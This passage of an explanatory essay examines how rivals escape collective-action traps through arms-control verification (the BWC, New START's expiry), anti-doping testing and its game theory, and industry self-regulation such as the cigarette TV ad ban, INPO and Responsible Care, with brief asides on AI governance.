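Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that the Biological Weapons Convention could not have worked, because satellites can't see inside laboratories and its members had not agreed to inspections. Later attempts to add inspections ran into the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Britain, Russia and the United States arranged mutual visits in 1992, but these stopped within a few years, partly because Russia kept its military laboratories closed. In 2001 the United States rejected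 a draft inspection system for the convention, saying it would fail to catch cheats and would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

### When civilian equipment can make weapons

Almost all weapons technologies have civilian uses, but some are much harder to control than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two reasons. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, close inspection exposes more secrets. They classified 24 technologies and found that almost none of those with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons, were covered by agreements. The classification relied on the researchers' judgment, and they knew which technologies had treaties.

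Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb, but because it happens at few sites, many governments accept inspectors there. Limits on long-range missiles are even easier to verify, because the missiles do not look like much else and have few other uses.

Chemical and biological weapons are both made with equipment that ordinary industries use. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, though, and the ingredients are often unusual enough for inspectors to track. A biological weapon can start from a single vial, and a factory can grow the rest within weeks in the same kind of tank that makes vaccines. Destroying a biological stockpile is therefore weak evidence that a country won't have one the next year. Verifying limits on software, including AI, would present a similar difficulty.

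### The end of New START

In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sending data and notifications, and said it would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data, although it published one more count that May: 1,419 warheads on 662 launchers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024).

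Both sides could still monitor each other by satellite. Without inspections, however, the US State Department could not be sure whether Russia had stayed within the treaty's limits. It concluded that Russia had not gone far above them, but might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. This had a precedent in SALT I, whose limits the superpowers kept respecting after they expired in 1977. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a better one, and his officials wanted it to include China and cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.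 Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

That conditional promise is the only limit left on the number of long-range nuclear weapons the two countries deploy, and it is neither binding nor subject to inspection. In July, a Russian envoy said the United States was not yet talking about adding warheads but was ready to use its spare capacity (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no basis for resuming arms-control talks (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026). A month later, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no talks on limits (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

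Other agreements remain in force, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but none of them caps the American or Russian arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed warheads by fully loading every missile and bomber, though it considers this highly unlikely. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, but adding warheads to American submarines would take many months, so a first year without a buildup is weak evidence that the restraint will last.

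The end of New START does not fit Coe and Vaynman's argument well. The two countries had inspected each other's missiles for decades and knew how to do so without revealing much. Putin's offer did not require inspectors, and American satellites had been good enough to rule out a large violation. The two sides disagreed over Ukraine, China and the weapons the treaty left out.

The two-player model can't capture China's role. China has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and it refuses to negotiate limits while the gap is so large. American officials who want a larger arsenal to deter China and Russia at once may see little benefit in a limit that binds only the United States and Russia, however well they can verify it.

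## Anti-doping: testing in a contest where only rank counts

A nuclear arsenal matters mainly in comparison with a rival's, but in a 100-meter final only the comparison matters, because the gold medal goes to the fastest runner, whatever the time. A contest like this, where rewards depend only on rank, is called positional. If a drug makes every runner 2% faster, they finish in the same order, and all of them have taken on its health risks without any benefit.

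A runner gains by doping whether or not rivals dope. Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize worth 100, the drug harms its user's health by the equivalent of 10, and a doped runner always beats a clean one. If both stay clean, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If both dope, the chances are still even, but the harm to their health leaves each with 40. A runner who dopes alone gets 90, and the clean rival gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) describes professional cycling in the same way.

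*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) shows that when one athlete is better than the other, the favorite may dope more often than the underdog and still win less often than in a clean contest. For example, if the favorite would win 80% of clean races and the drug's cost is raised to 45, Berentsen's formulas imply that the favorite dopes 58% of the time, the underdog dopes 42% of the time, and the favorite wins only 73% of races. After subtracting the drug's cost, the favorite's expected payoff falls from 80 to 47 and the underdog's from 20 to 8. No equilibrium in the model leaves either athlete better off than a contest without drugs.

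### When the risk of getting caught is enough

Let q be the chance of getting caught, g the gain from doping undetected and f the penalty. Doping pays on average when

(1 − q)g > qf

With g = 100 and f = 400, the two sides are equal at q = 0.2, so testing must catch at least one doper in five. The penalty f depends on what an athlete has left to lose. For a veteran about to retire, a four-year ban might mean an f of only 50, and testing would then have to catch two dopers in three. Repeated play has the same weakness near a known last round.

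The chance q covers everything that might expose an athlete, so a single test can contribute much less than 20%. *Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail* (Hermann and Henneberg, 2014) estimated that 12 tests a year would catch about a third of athletes who dope continuously, if the drug stays detectable for 48 hours. Catching all of them would take 16 to 50 tests each, at a cost of about $25,000. According to The Hindu, the study estimated a 2.9% chance that one random test catches a doper. At that rate, it would take eight independent tests to create a 20% risk of being caught.

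Athletes act on the risk of punishment they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024) cites an estimate that sanctions deter only if people think the chance of punishment is at least 30%.

Whether athletes dope also depends on how prizes are divided. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) models a field of equally good athletes in which anyone who dopes beats everyone who doesn't. If eight runners compete for prizes that fall in equal steps from 80 to 10, doping moves a runner up by 3.5 places on average, worth 35, however many others dope. All eight therefore dope if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss) is below 35, and none do if it is above 35.

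If the winner instead takes 80 and the others get nothing, the first runner to dope gains 70, because a one-in-eight chance of winning becomes a certainty. The eighth to dope gains only 10. With an expected penalty of 30, two runners dope and six stay clean, but deterring those two as well would take an expected penalty of more than 70. Cheating is therefore hardest to eliminate when nearly everyone else is clean and the winner takes nearly everything. Berentsen proposed making the penalty depend on an athlete's rank, which in his model keeps the contest clean with fewer tests.

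### From the banned list to the appeal

Sports organizations and governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 to coordinate rules that had differed between sports and countries. Its World Anti-Doping Code dates from 2003. The current edition took effect in 2021, and Sport Integrity Australia, a government agency, says the next will take effect on 1 January 2027. WADA writes the rules and checks that others apply them, while national agencies and sports federations do most of the testing.

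The process starts with a list of prohibited substances and methods, which WADA updates every year. Leading athletes then have to report where they will be. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The RTP* explains that those in track and field file their whereabouts every quarter and name a 60-minute slot each day when testers can find them without notice. For cricketers, the ICC's *Whereabouts failures* states that any three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation.

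Testers can also turn up outside that slot, even at night. Such tests matter because an athlete can take some drugs in training and be clean by race day. The International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many federations, took 54.6% of its 2024 samples outside competitions, according to its 2025 report.

Laboratories can keep samples for up to ten years and test them again with better methods. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* reports that by 2017, retests of about 1,100 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had caught about 100 athletes. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Olympics from 1968 to 2012, 57% of them uncovered by retests.

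Athletes whose samples are stored risk being caught by tests that don't exist yet, but the punishment comes late. If an athlete values each year at 0.9 times the one before, a penalty of 400 that arrives eight years later counts as only 172 today. In one survey, German athletes rated retests half as effective a deterrent as prompt detection. Westmattelmann and colleagues found that storing more samples for longer reduced doping in their simulations, with diminishing returns, but they assumed that retests improve over time.

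Since 2009, testers have also used the athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over several years. Experts look for changes that doping would explain and can build a case without finding a drug. An athlete who tests positive can demand analysis of a second bottle from the same sample. Bans usually last two or four years. International athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and so can WADA if it thinks a national agency was too lenient.

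### How many athletes dope

Lauritzen and Solheim report that laboratories analyzed about 1.64 million samples from 2013 to 2019, and that 0.66% led to a doping violation. In 2023, 0.80% of 288,865 samples were positive, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. These rates understate the share of athletes caught, since testers often sample the same person many times. If 20 athletes give 200 samples and one is positive, the rate is 0.5% of samples but 5% of athletes.

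Surveys suggest that many more athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports on a survey of 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete had answered.

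Researchers can work out the share of dopers from the overall share of yes answers. Suppose 46% of athletes say yes. About a third of athletes get the birthday question and half of those say yes, which accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 29 points come from the two thirds who get the doping question, so about 44% of that group admit doping.

The same athletes, or others at the same event, also took a second survey. They read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, which were much lower. The official test results in the table come from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

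| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive official tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday-or-doping question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting true statements | 21.2% | 10.6% |

Petróczi and colleagues urged caution about the high estimates because most comparable studies of elite athletes had found between 0 and 25%, and because many people do not follow the instructions in such surveys. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the counting method had put the use of vitamins and other supplements in Doha at 8.6%, whereas other research suggests about 70%. Athletes had to keep the count in their heads, so they may have forgotten some true statements. A model that allows for this estimates that at least 36.7% of athletes in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha had doped. It fits the answers about as well as the model of Petróczi and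 colleagues, so the counting survey cannot show which model is right.

Careless answers could also distort the higher estimates, because if everyone answered at random, the birthday method would report 50% doping regardless of the true rate. But random answers alone are unlikely to explain these estimates. If the true rate in Daegu was 20%, about 79% of athletes would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6%. The Doha estimate was 57.1%, so random answers would have lowered it toward 50%. Allowing for various kinds of wrong answers, Ulrich and colleagues put the rates at 30% or more in Daegu and 45% or more in Doha. They do not claim that doping is still this common.

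Newer estimates are lower. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies and put past-year doping among competitive athletes at 14.1% in multi-sport samples and 12.7% in single-sport samples. The athletes ranged from schoolboys to Olympic-level competitors, so the average probably understates doping at the top. Willison (2025), in *One in five Commonwealth Games athletes admitted to doping*, reports that a survey of more than 900 athletes at the 2022 Commonwealth Games put the figure at 21%, which researchers later revised to 16%. Their revised estimate for that year's Spanish athletics championships was 28%.

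Even the lower estimates are many times the share of positive tests, so tests miss most dopers. We can infer little from this about how many others they deter. Sagoe and colleagues found no significant difference in doping rates between competitive athletes and recreational ones, who are rarely tested. Competitive athletes have more to gain from doping, so similar rates might mean that testing deters some of them. But the recreational samples included bodybuilders, who may have raised the recreational rate.

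### When the monitor answers to the monitored

Farmers around Valencia elected the officials who policed their water, and it worked well. A guard who ignored a theft let down the farmers who employed him. A national anti-doping agency is also close to the people it monitors, but if it hides a positive test, it mostly harms athletes in other countries, and its own country may win a medal. Each country therefore has a reason to be lenient at home, even though it wants the others to test honestly.

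Russia went furthest in hiding its athletes' doping. From 2011 to 2015, the Moscow laboratory gave the names of athletes who tested positive to the sports ministry, which decided whom to protect. The laboratory then recorded those athletes' samples as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed samples at night through a hole in the wall to the security service, which opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. The staff then replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. Richard McLaren, the Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. The Russian government denied running a state doping program.

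Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA about doping in 2010. WADA said it lacked the power to investigate such cases until the rules changed in 2015. The story came out in December 2014 because Stepanov and his wife Yuliya, a runner, went to the German broadcaster ARD. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the inspectors came from the rival country.

Punishing Russia was also difficult. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes of violations in Sochi because the evidence against each of them was too weak. WADA imposed a four-year ban on Russia in 2019, after finding that someone had altered data from the Moscow laboratory before handing it over. The court halved the ban, and many Russians competed without their flag.

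The dispute over Chinese swimmers is less clear-cut. In April 2024, the New York Times and ARD reported that 23 of them had tested positive in January 2021 for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency had concluded that traces in a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. It cleared the swimmers without suspending them or announcing the cases, and several of them won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. WADA did not appeal, saying it had no evidence to disprove contamination. The low concentrations and the shared hotel fit that explanation, but nobody established how the drug got into the kitchen.

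Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case, found no favoritism toward China and called the decision not to appeal reasonable. The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA of a cover-up, which WADA denied, and US authorities opened a federal investigation. The International Olympic Committee responded when it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, adding a contract clause that lets it take the Games away if the United States does not respect WADA's authority. The US government still withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA of about $3.6 million, the largest of any government, and lost its eligibility for a seat on WADA's board.

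Withholding money may be the only way for a government to press for reform, but a government could also withhold it out of anger that WADA had caught its athletes. Test results can't show which agencies are trustworthy. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that 3.6% of the samples India's agency collected in 2024 were positive, compared with 0.2% of China's. China's lower rate may mean that its athletes are cleaner or that its tests catch fewer of those who dope.

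One response has been to move testing away from federations, which also have reputations to protect. The International Testing Agency took on this role in 2018. In the agency's 2026 announcement, its former chair described independence at that time as "an ambition more than a reality". More than 80 organizations now use and pay for its services, so the agency still depends on the bodies whose sports it tests. Outside evaluators of AI companies may face the same difficulty.

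### The Enhanced Games

Some people would rather drop the rule. Haugen and colleagues recall that shortly before WADA's creation, Juan Antonio Samaranch, then president of the International Olympic Committee, suggested that sport should allow doping as long as it was safe. The public reacted fiercely. In May 2026, a private company tried the idea in Las Vegas with the first Enhanced Games, which encouraged performance-enhancing drugs. *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs* (Pelshaw, 2026) describes how several athletes had trained in Abu Dhabi while taking the drugs.

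Competitors at the Enhanced Games beat only one world record but collected "life-changing paychecks", according to *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026). Even swimmers who finished last earned money under the prize rules in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026). Hunter Armstrong, a swimmer who competed without drugs, said in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) that eight members of the US national team, some of them Olympic champions, had asked him how to enter the next Games.

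A single record is weak evidence about what drugs can do, because the field was small and most of the world's best athletes stayed away. Interest in the next event is better evidence of the appeal of money than of the effects of drugs. Such events could still weaken the existing rules by giving athletes another way to earn a living. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, anticipated this in 2025 with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in them, much as the fur seal treaty barred outsiders' skins from its members' markets.

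Legalizing doping would remove the need to lie about it, but athletes would still gain by taking more than their rivals. To keep doses safe, organizers would have to set a limit and test for it, and athletes would be tempted to exceed that limit, as they are now tempted to break the ban.

### A partial escape

Doping control has probably changed athletes' behavior, although the evidence is indirect. The women's world records in the shot put and discus date from 1987 and 1988, shortly before track and field introduced regular unannounced tests. Those tests may have forced throwers to take smaller doses, but the East German and Soviet doping programs ended around the same time.

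Testing can limit doses even when it can't prove doping. EPO is a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, and in the 1990s cycling officials could not distinguish injected EPO from the natural kind. Berentsen explains that they instead barred men from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. A rider could still dope up to that limit, but much higher doses became risky.

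The system has also kept its nearly worldwide membership since the Russian scandal, and sports have not abandoned the ban as new drugs have appeared. It is more than a standoff between testers and cheats, but well short of a full escape. Many top athletes still dope, and most of them are not caught. In countries that protect their own athletes, the chance of getting caught may be far below the one in five that the worked example requires.

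## Rules that competing firms asked for

Companies sometimes ask for restrictions on themselves because the same rules would bind their competitors. Each company is spending money on something only because its competitors are, and it would fall behind if it stopped alone. Similarly, an athlete who would rather stay clean has good reason to support a doping ban, because it also binds rivals whose doping puts clean athletes at a disadvantage.

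### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury when another player hit him with a stick. Most professional hockey players still didn't wear helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a player who told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would now wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston could see he did not.

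One player's remark is weak evidence of what the other players wanted, but a column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

Hockey players gave two kinds of reasons for not wearing helmets. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage on the ice. If so, a player does better without one whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Others were vain or feared ridicule. Those concerns fade once enough players wear helmets, so their situation was closer to an assurance game. A rule solves both problems. It also keeps people from seeing a helmet as a sign of timidity, just as nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, when most players already wore them, so fear of ridicule had probably been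 a large part of the problem.

Schelling also asked how many people have to accept a restriction before they gain from it, even if everyone else ignores it. In the earlier example of ten herders, an extra animal earns its owner 1 and costs each herder 0.2. If all ten add an animal, each ends up 1 worse off. If only four do, they gain 0.2 each, and the six who hold back lose 0.8 each instead of 1. Six is the smallest group that benefits from holding back, but each member would do better by leaving, so the group still needs a rule that binds its members.

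### Cigarette companies leave television

Television advertising put American cigarette companies in a similar position. Suppose two companies each earn 100 if neither advertises on television. A campaign costs 30, and it takes 50 from a rival that stays off the air. If both advertise, they win no customers from each other and have each spent 30 for nothing:

| | B stays off television | B advertises |
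|---|---|---|
| **A stays off television** | 100, 100 | 50, 120 |
| **A advertises** | 120, 50 | 70, 70 |

Each company advertises whatever the other does, and a ban would raise both from 70 to 100. This assumes that commercials only move smokers from one brand to another. Frank Saunders, a Philip Morris executive, said in 1971 that this was their main purpose, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He had an interest in denying that commercials created new smokers. But *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) also found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban.

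In 1967, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also broadcast messages against smoking. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* puts the required ratio at one for every four cigarette ads. Each company's commercials now led to messages that hurt the whole industry. Suppose the messages prompted by each campaign cost each company 10. If both companies advertise, they now earn 50 each instead of 70, so a ban is worth 50 to each instead of 30. But neither has a reason to stop alone, because advertising still pays more whatever the rival does (110 against 100 if the rival stays off the air, and 50 against 40 if it advertises).

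Early in 1969, the Federal Communications Commission threatened to ban cigarette commercials. On July 22, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, spoke for all nine American manufacturers when he told a Senate subcommittee that the industry was willing to stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970. The September date comes from the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. Time's *Tobacco* reports that the manufacturers offered to stop sooner, on December 31, 1969, if the broadcasters would release them from their contracts.

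Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials and had proposed phasing them out over three years. The cigarette companies feared that broadcasters would sue them for collusion, so they asked for protection from antitrust law, which the broadcasters' association promised to fight. Congress made an agreement among the companies unnecessary by banning the commercials. President Nixon signed the law on April 1, 1970, and it took effect on January 2, 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*.

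The law gave the companies more than an end to the commercials. Mother Jones reports that Cullman's bargain with Congress kept any mention of cancer out of the new warning labels and added a clause limiting what states could do, which the industry later used as a defense against lawsuits. Cullman also expected the ban to keep out new competitors, because launching a brand without television would be too expensive.

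### What the ban changed

The companies saved money only for a while. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but exceeded its old level within five years. The later version of the paper attributes 74% of this increase to how competition in the industry developed and 26% to learning. The law had closed only one advertising channel, so companies moved into print, and by the 1980s they were spending most on discount coupons and payments to retailers.

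Profits may still have risen, because competition seems to have weakened. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and found that competition fell and profits rose. Studies of tobacco companies' share prices had mixed results. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) concluded that the ban helped the companies, but Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) found no such gain. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stick to their usual brand, which would favor established companies, but also more sensitive to price, which would help newcomers with lower prices.

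Evidence that the ban kept out new brands is mostly indirect. Cullman's expectation shows a motive. The industry was already down to nine manufacturers before the ban, so few newcomers afterward would prove little. Quebec's ban on advertising to children offers a better comparison. Older and better-known brands of children's breakfast cereal have a larger share of the market there than in places that allow such advertising.

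Cigarette sales rose at first after the ban, as EBSCO notes. Sales per person had begun to fall in 1968, and Time gave some of the credit to the messages against smoking. Stations no longer had to broadcast those messages once the cigarette commercials were gone, so the law removed a deterrent along with the advertising. Smoking declined in later decades, but so much else changed, including higher taxes and limits on smoking indoors, that it is hard to tell how much the ban contributed.

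This let the companies partly escape a contest they disliked, but the public benefited much less, at least in the first few years.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Companies can also write rules for themselves. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other nuclear plants realized that one more accident, at any plant, could destroy the industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*, and in it he credits them with transforming safety through self-regulation.

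That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. About 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company that owned the plant.

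INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades brought plant owners higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment. Their insurer, which they owned jointly, also required them to belong to INPO or to show that they had equally good oversight, and no owner ever tried to do without INPO. INPO kept its grades confidential but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that could close a plant, about serious problems.

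The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this arrangement. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with more inspections and letters, and eventually the federal agency ordered the plant shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

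INPO reports large improvements. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum output over a year and had about seven automatic shutdowns. By 2010 it produced about 91% and the average plant had none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its former level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because there is no group of similar plants without it to compare, federal regulation also changed after the accident, and owners had a commercial reason to keep their plants running. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial, a problem that the International Testing Agency also has in sport.

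INPO had unusual advantages. James Ellis, who had run INPO, asked in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries have not managed to copy it. He pointed out that most electric utilities served separate regions and so competed little. They also used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect, so an inspector from another company was not much of a threat. The oil spill commission acknowledged that oil companies had more to hide from one another.

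### Responsible Care

American chemical companies had a similar problem with their shared reputation. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a program with more than 100 management practices covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and transport.

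Responsible Care specified what companies had to work on but not how much they had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could set its own target. Each company graded its own progress, and nobody outside checked the grades. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the program, but it never did in the first decade.

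King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants.

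King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. This way, a company doesn't score worse merely for being large or for making products that are always dirty to produce.

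Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, with more to lose from a bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores. This difference was small compared with the standard deviation of company scores, which was 0.8. It was statistically significant in the main analysis but not when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company. The second analysis had little chance of detecting an effect because few companies joined or left during those years.

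Total emissions give a clearer picture, because the data start before the program did. The table shows how much faster companies cut their toxicity-weighted emissions from 1990 on than in the three years before, in percentage points a year. It combines the estimates of King and Lenox for the industry and for members:

| Type of analysis | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
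| Comparing each company with itself | 11.9 | 1.1 |

Non-members cut emissions faster after the program began, while members continued at nearly the same pace. The program may have shifted public attention from its members to other firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have already made the easiest cuts. King and Lenox found only weak evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members, but were more confident that the program did not speed up members' improvement. Across the industry, emissions fell by nearly half.

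The program later became stricter. In 2002, an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes and begun a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King has since argued that effective schemes usually combine impartial checks with pressure from governments or campaigners, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

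A weak voluntary scheme can do harm if it replaces a law. American electric utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, and followed a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash over the surrounding land and rivers.

### Ending waste or shutting out rivals

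Economists have long suspected that companies ask for rules mainly to protect themselves from competition. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. His argument follows from Olson's point that a few companies that each stand to gain millions will organize, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not.

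Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In the cigarette case, health campaigners played the Baptists' role, and Cullman, like the bootleggers, had a financial reason to agree with them.

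To judge whether a rule is good for anyone besides the companies, we need to look at how it affects everyone else, not at the companies' own payoffs. Olson's firms, which all wanted a higher price, were also in a collective-action trap, and they could have escaped it by forming a price-fixing cartel. Schelling warned in a footnote that people trying to get out of such a trap may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly".

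The source of the companies' gain matters, for instance. If they stop buying commercials that cancel each other out, they save money without charging customers more, although broadcasters lose income. If their profits rise because they no longer compete on price, the money comes from their customers. Cigarettes are a harder case because a higher price also leads some people to smoke less.

A rule that shuts out rivals should also reduce the number or market share of new companies, compared with earlier years or with places that have no such rule. Under a hockey helmet rule, new players pay no more for a helmet than veterans do. Alaska's halibut quotas favored existing boat owners over newcomers, but they also ended the race to fish, so a rule can solve a collective-action problem and still favor incumbents.

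Finally, the harm that justified the rule should fall by more than it would have fallen anyway. Responsible Care fails this test on toxic emissions, because its members did no better than other companies, and the cigarette ban failed it at first. INPO probably passes, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

Antitrust exemptions, which AI companies have also requested, are risky because companies that are allowed to discuss one restriction can easily go on to discuss prices. Tobacco companies asked for an exemption again in 1997, as part of a proposed legal settlement that would have restricted their marketing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called the request premature and said any exemption should be very narrow, covering only an agreement to comply with the settlement's restrictions. According to the FTC, its chairman, Robert Pitofsky,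 also warned against immunity that was "unnecessary, imprecise or excessively broad". Congress had avoided the problem in 1970 by writing the ban into law, which also bound any company that entered the market later.

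## Leadership by one powerful actor, and the Basel bank capital accords

Congress could impose an advertising ban on every cigarette company because it had authority over all of them. No institution has such authority over countries, but one country may be strong enough to play that role. It can pay for what they all want or penalize those that refuse to cooperate.

### When one actor pays for everyone

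Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Suppose seven states would get a total benefit of 100 from a patrol that keeps the sea safe, and the patrol costs 30. The largest state gets 40 of the benefit and the other six get 10 each. The largest state would gain 10 even after paying the whole cost, so it pays, and the other six benefit without paying. If its share of the benefit were only 25, it would not pay either, and the group would miss out on a net gain of 70.

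Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good. If a second patrol would cost another 30 and add 60 in benefits, the group should buy it, but the largest state would get only 24 of that 60 and would refuse to buy it alone. The model of military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) also implies that members together spend too little, and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. The paper supports this with data from NATO and the United Nations.

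The economist Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy. He argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe because Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was not yet willing to. Small and medium-sized countries would each wait for another country to do it, so "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", as *Hegemonic stability theory* quotes him. Political scientists named the idea after the hegemon, a state far more powerful than the rest.

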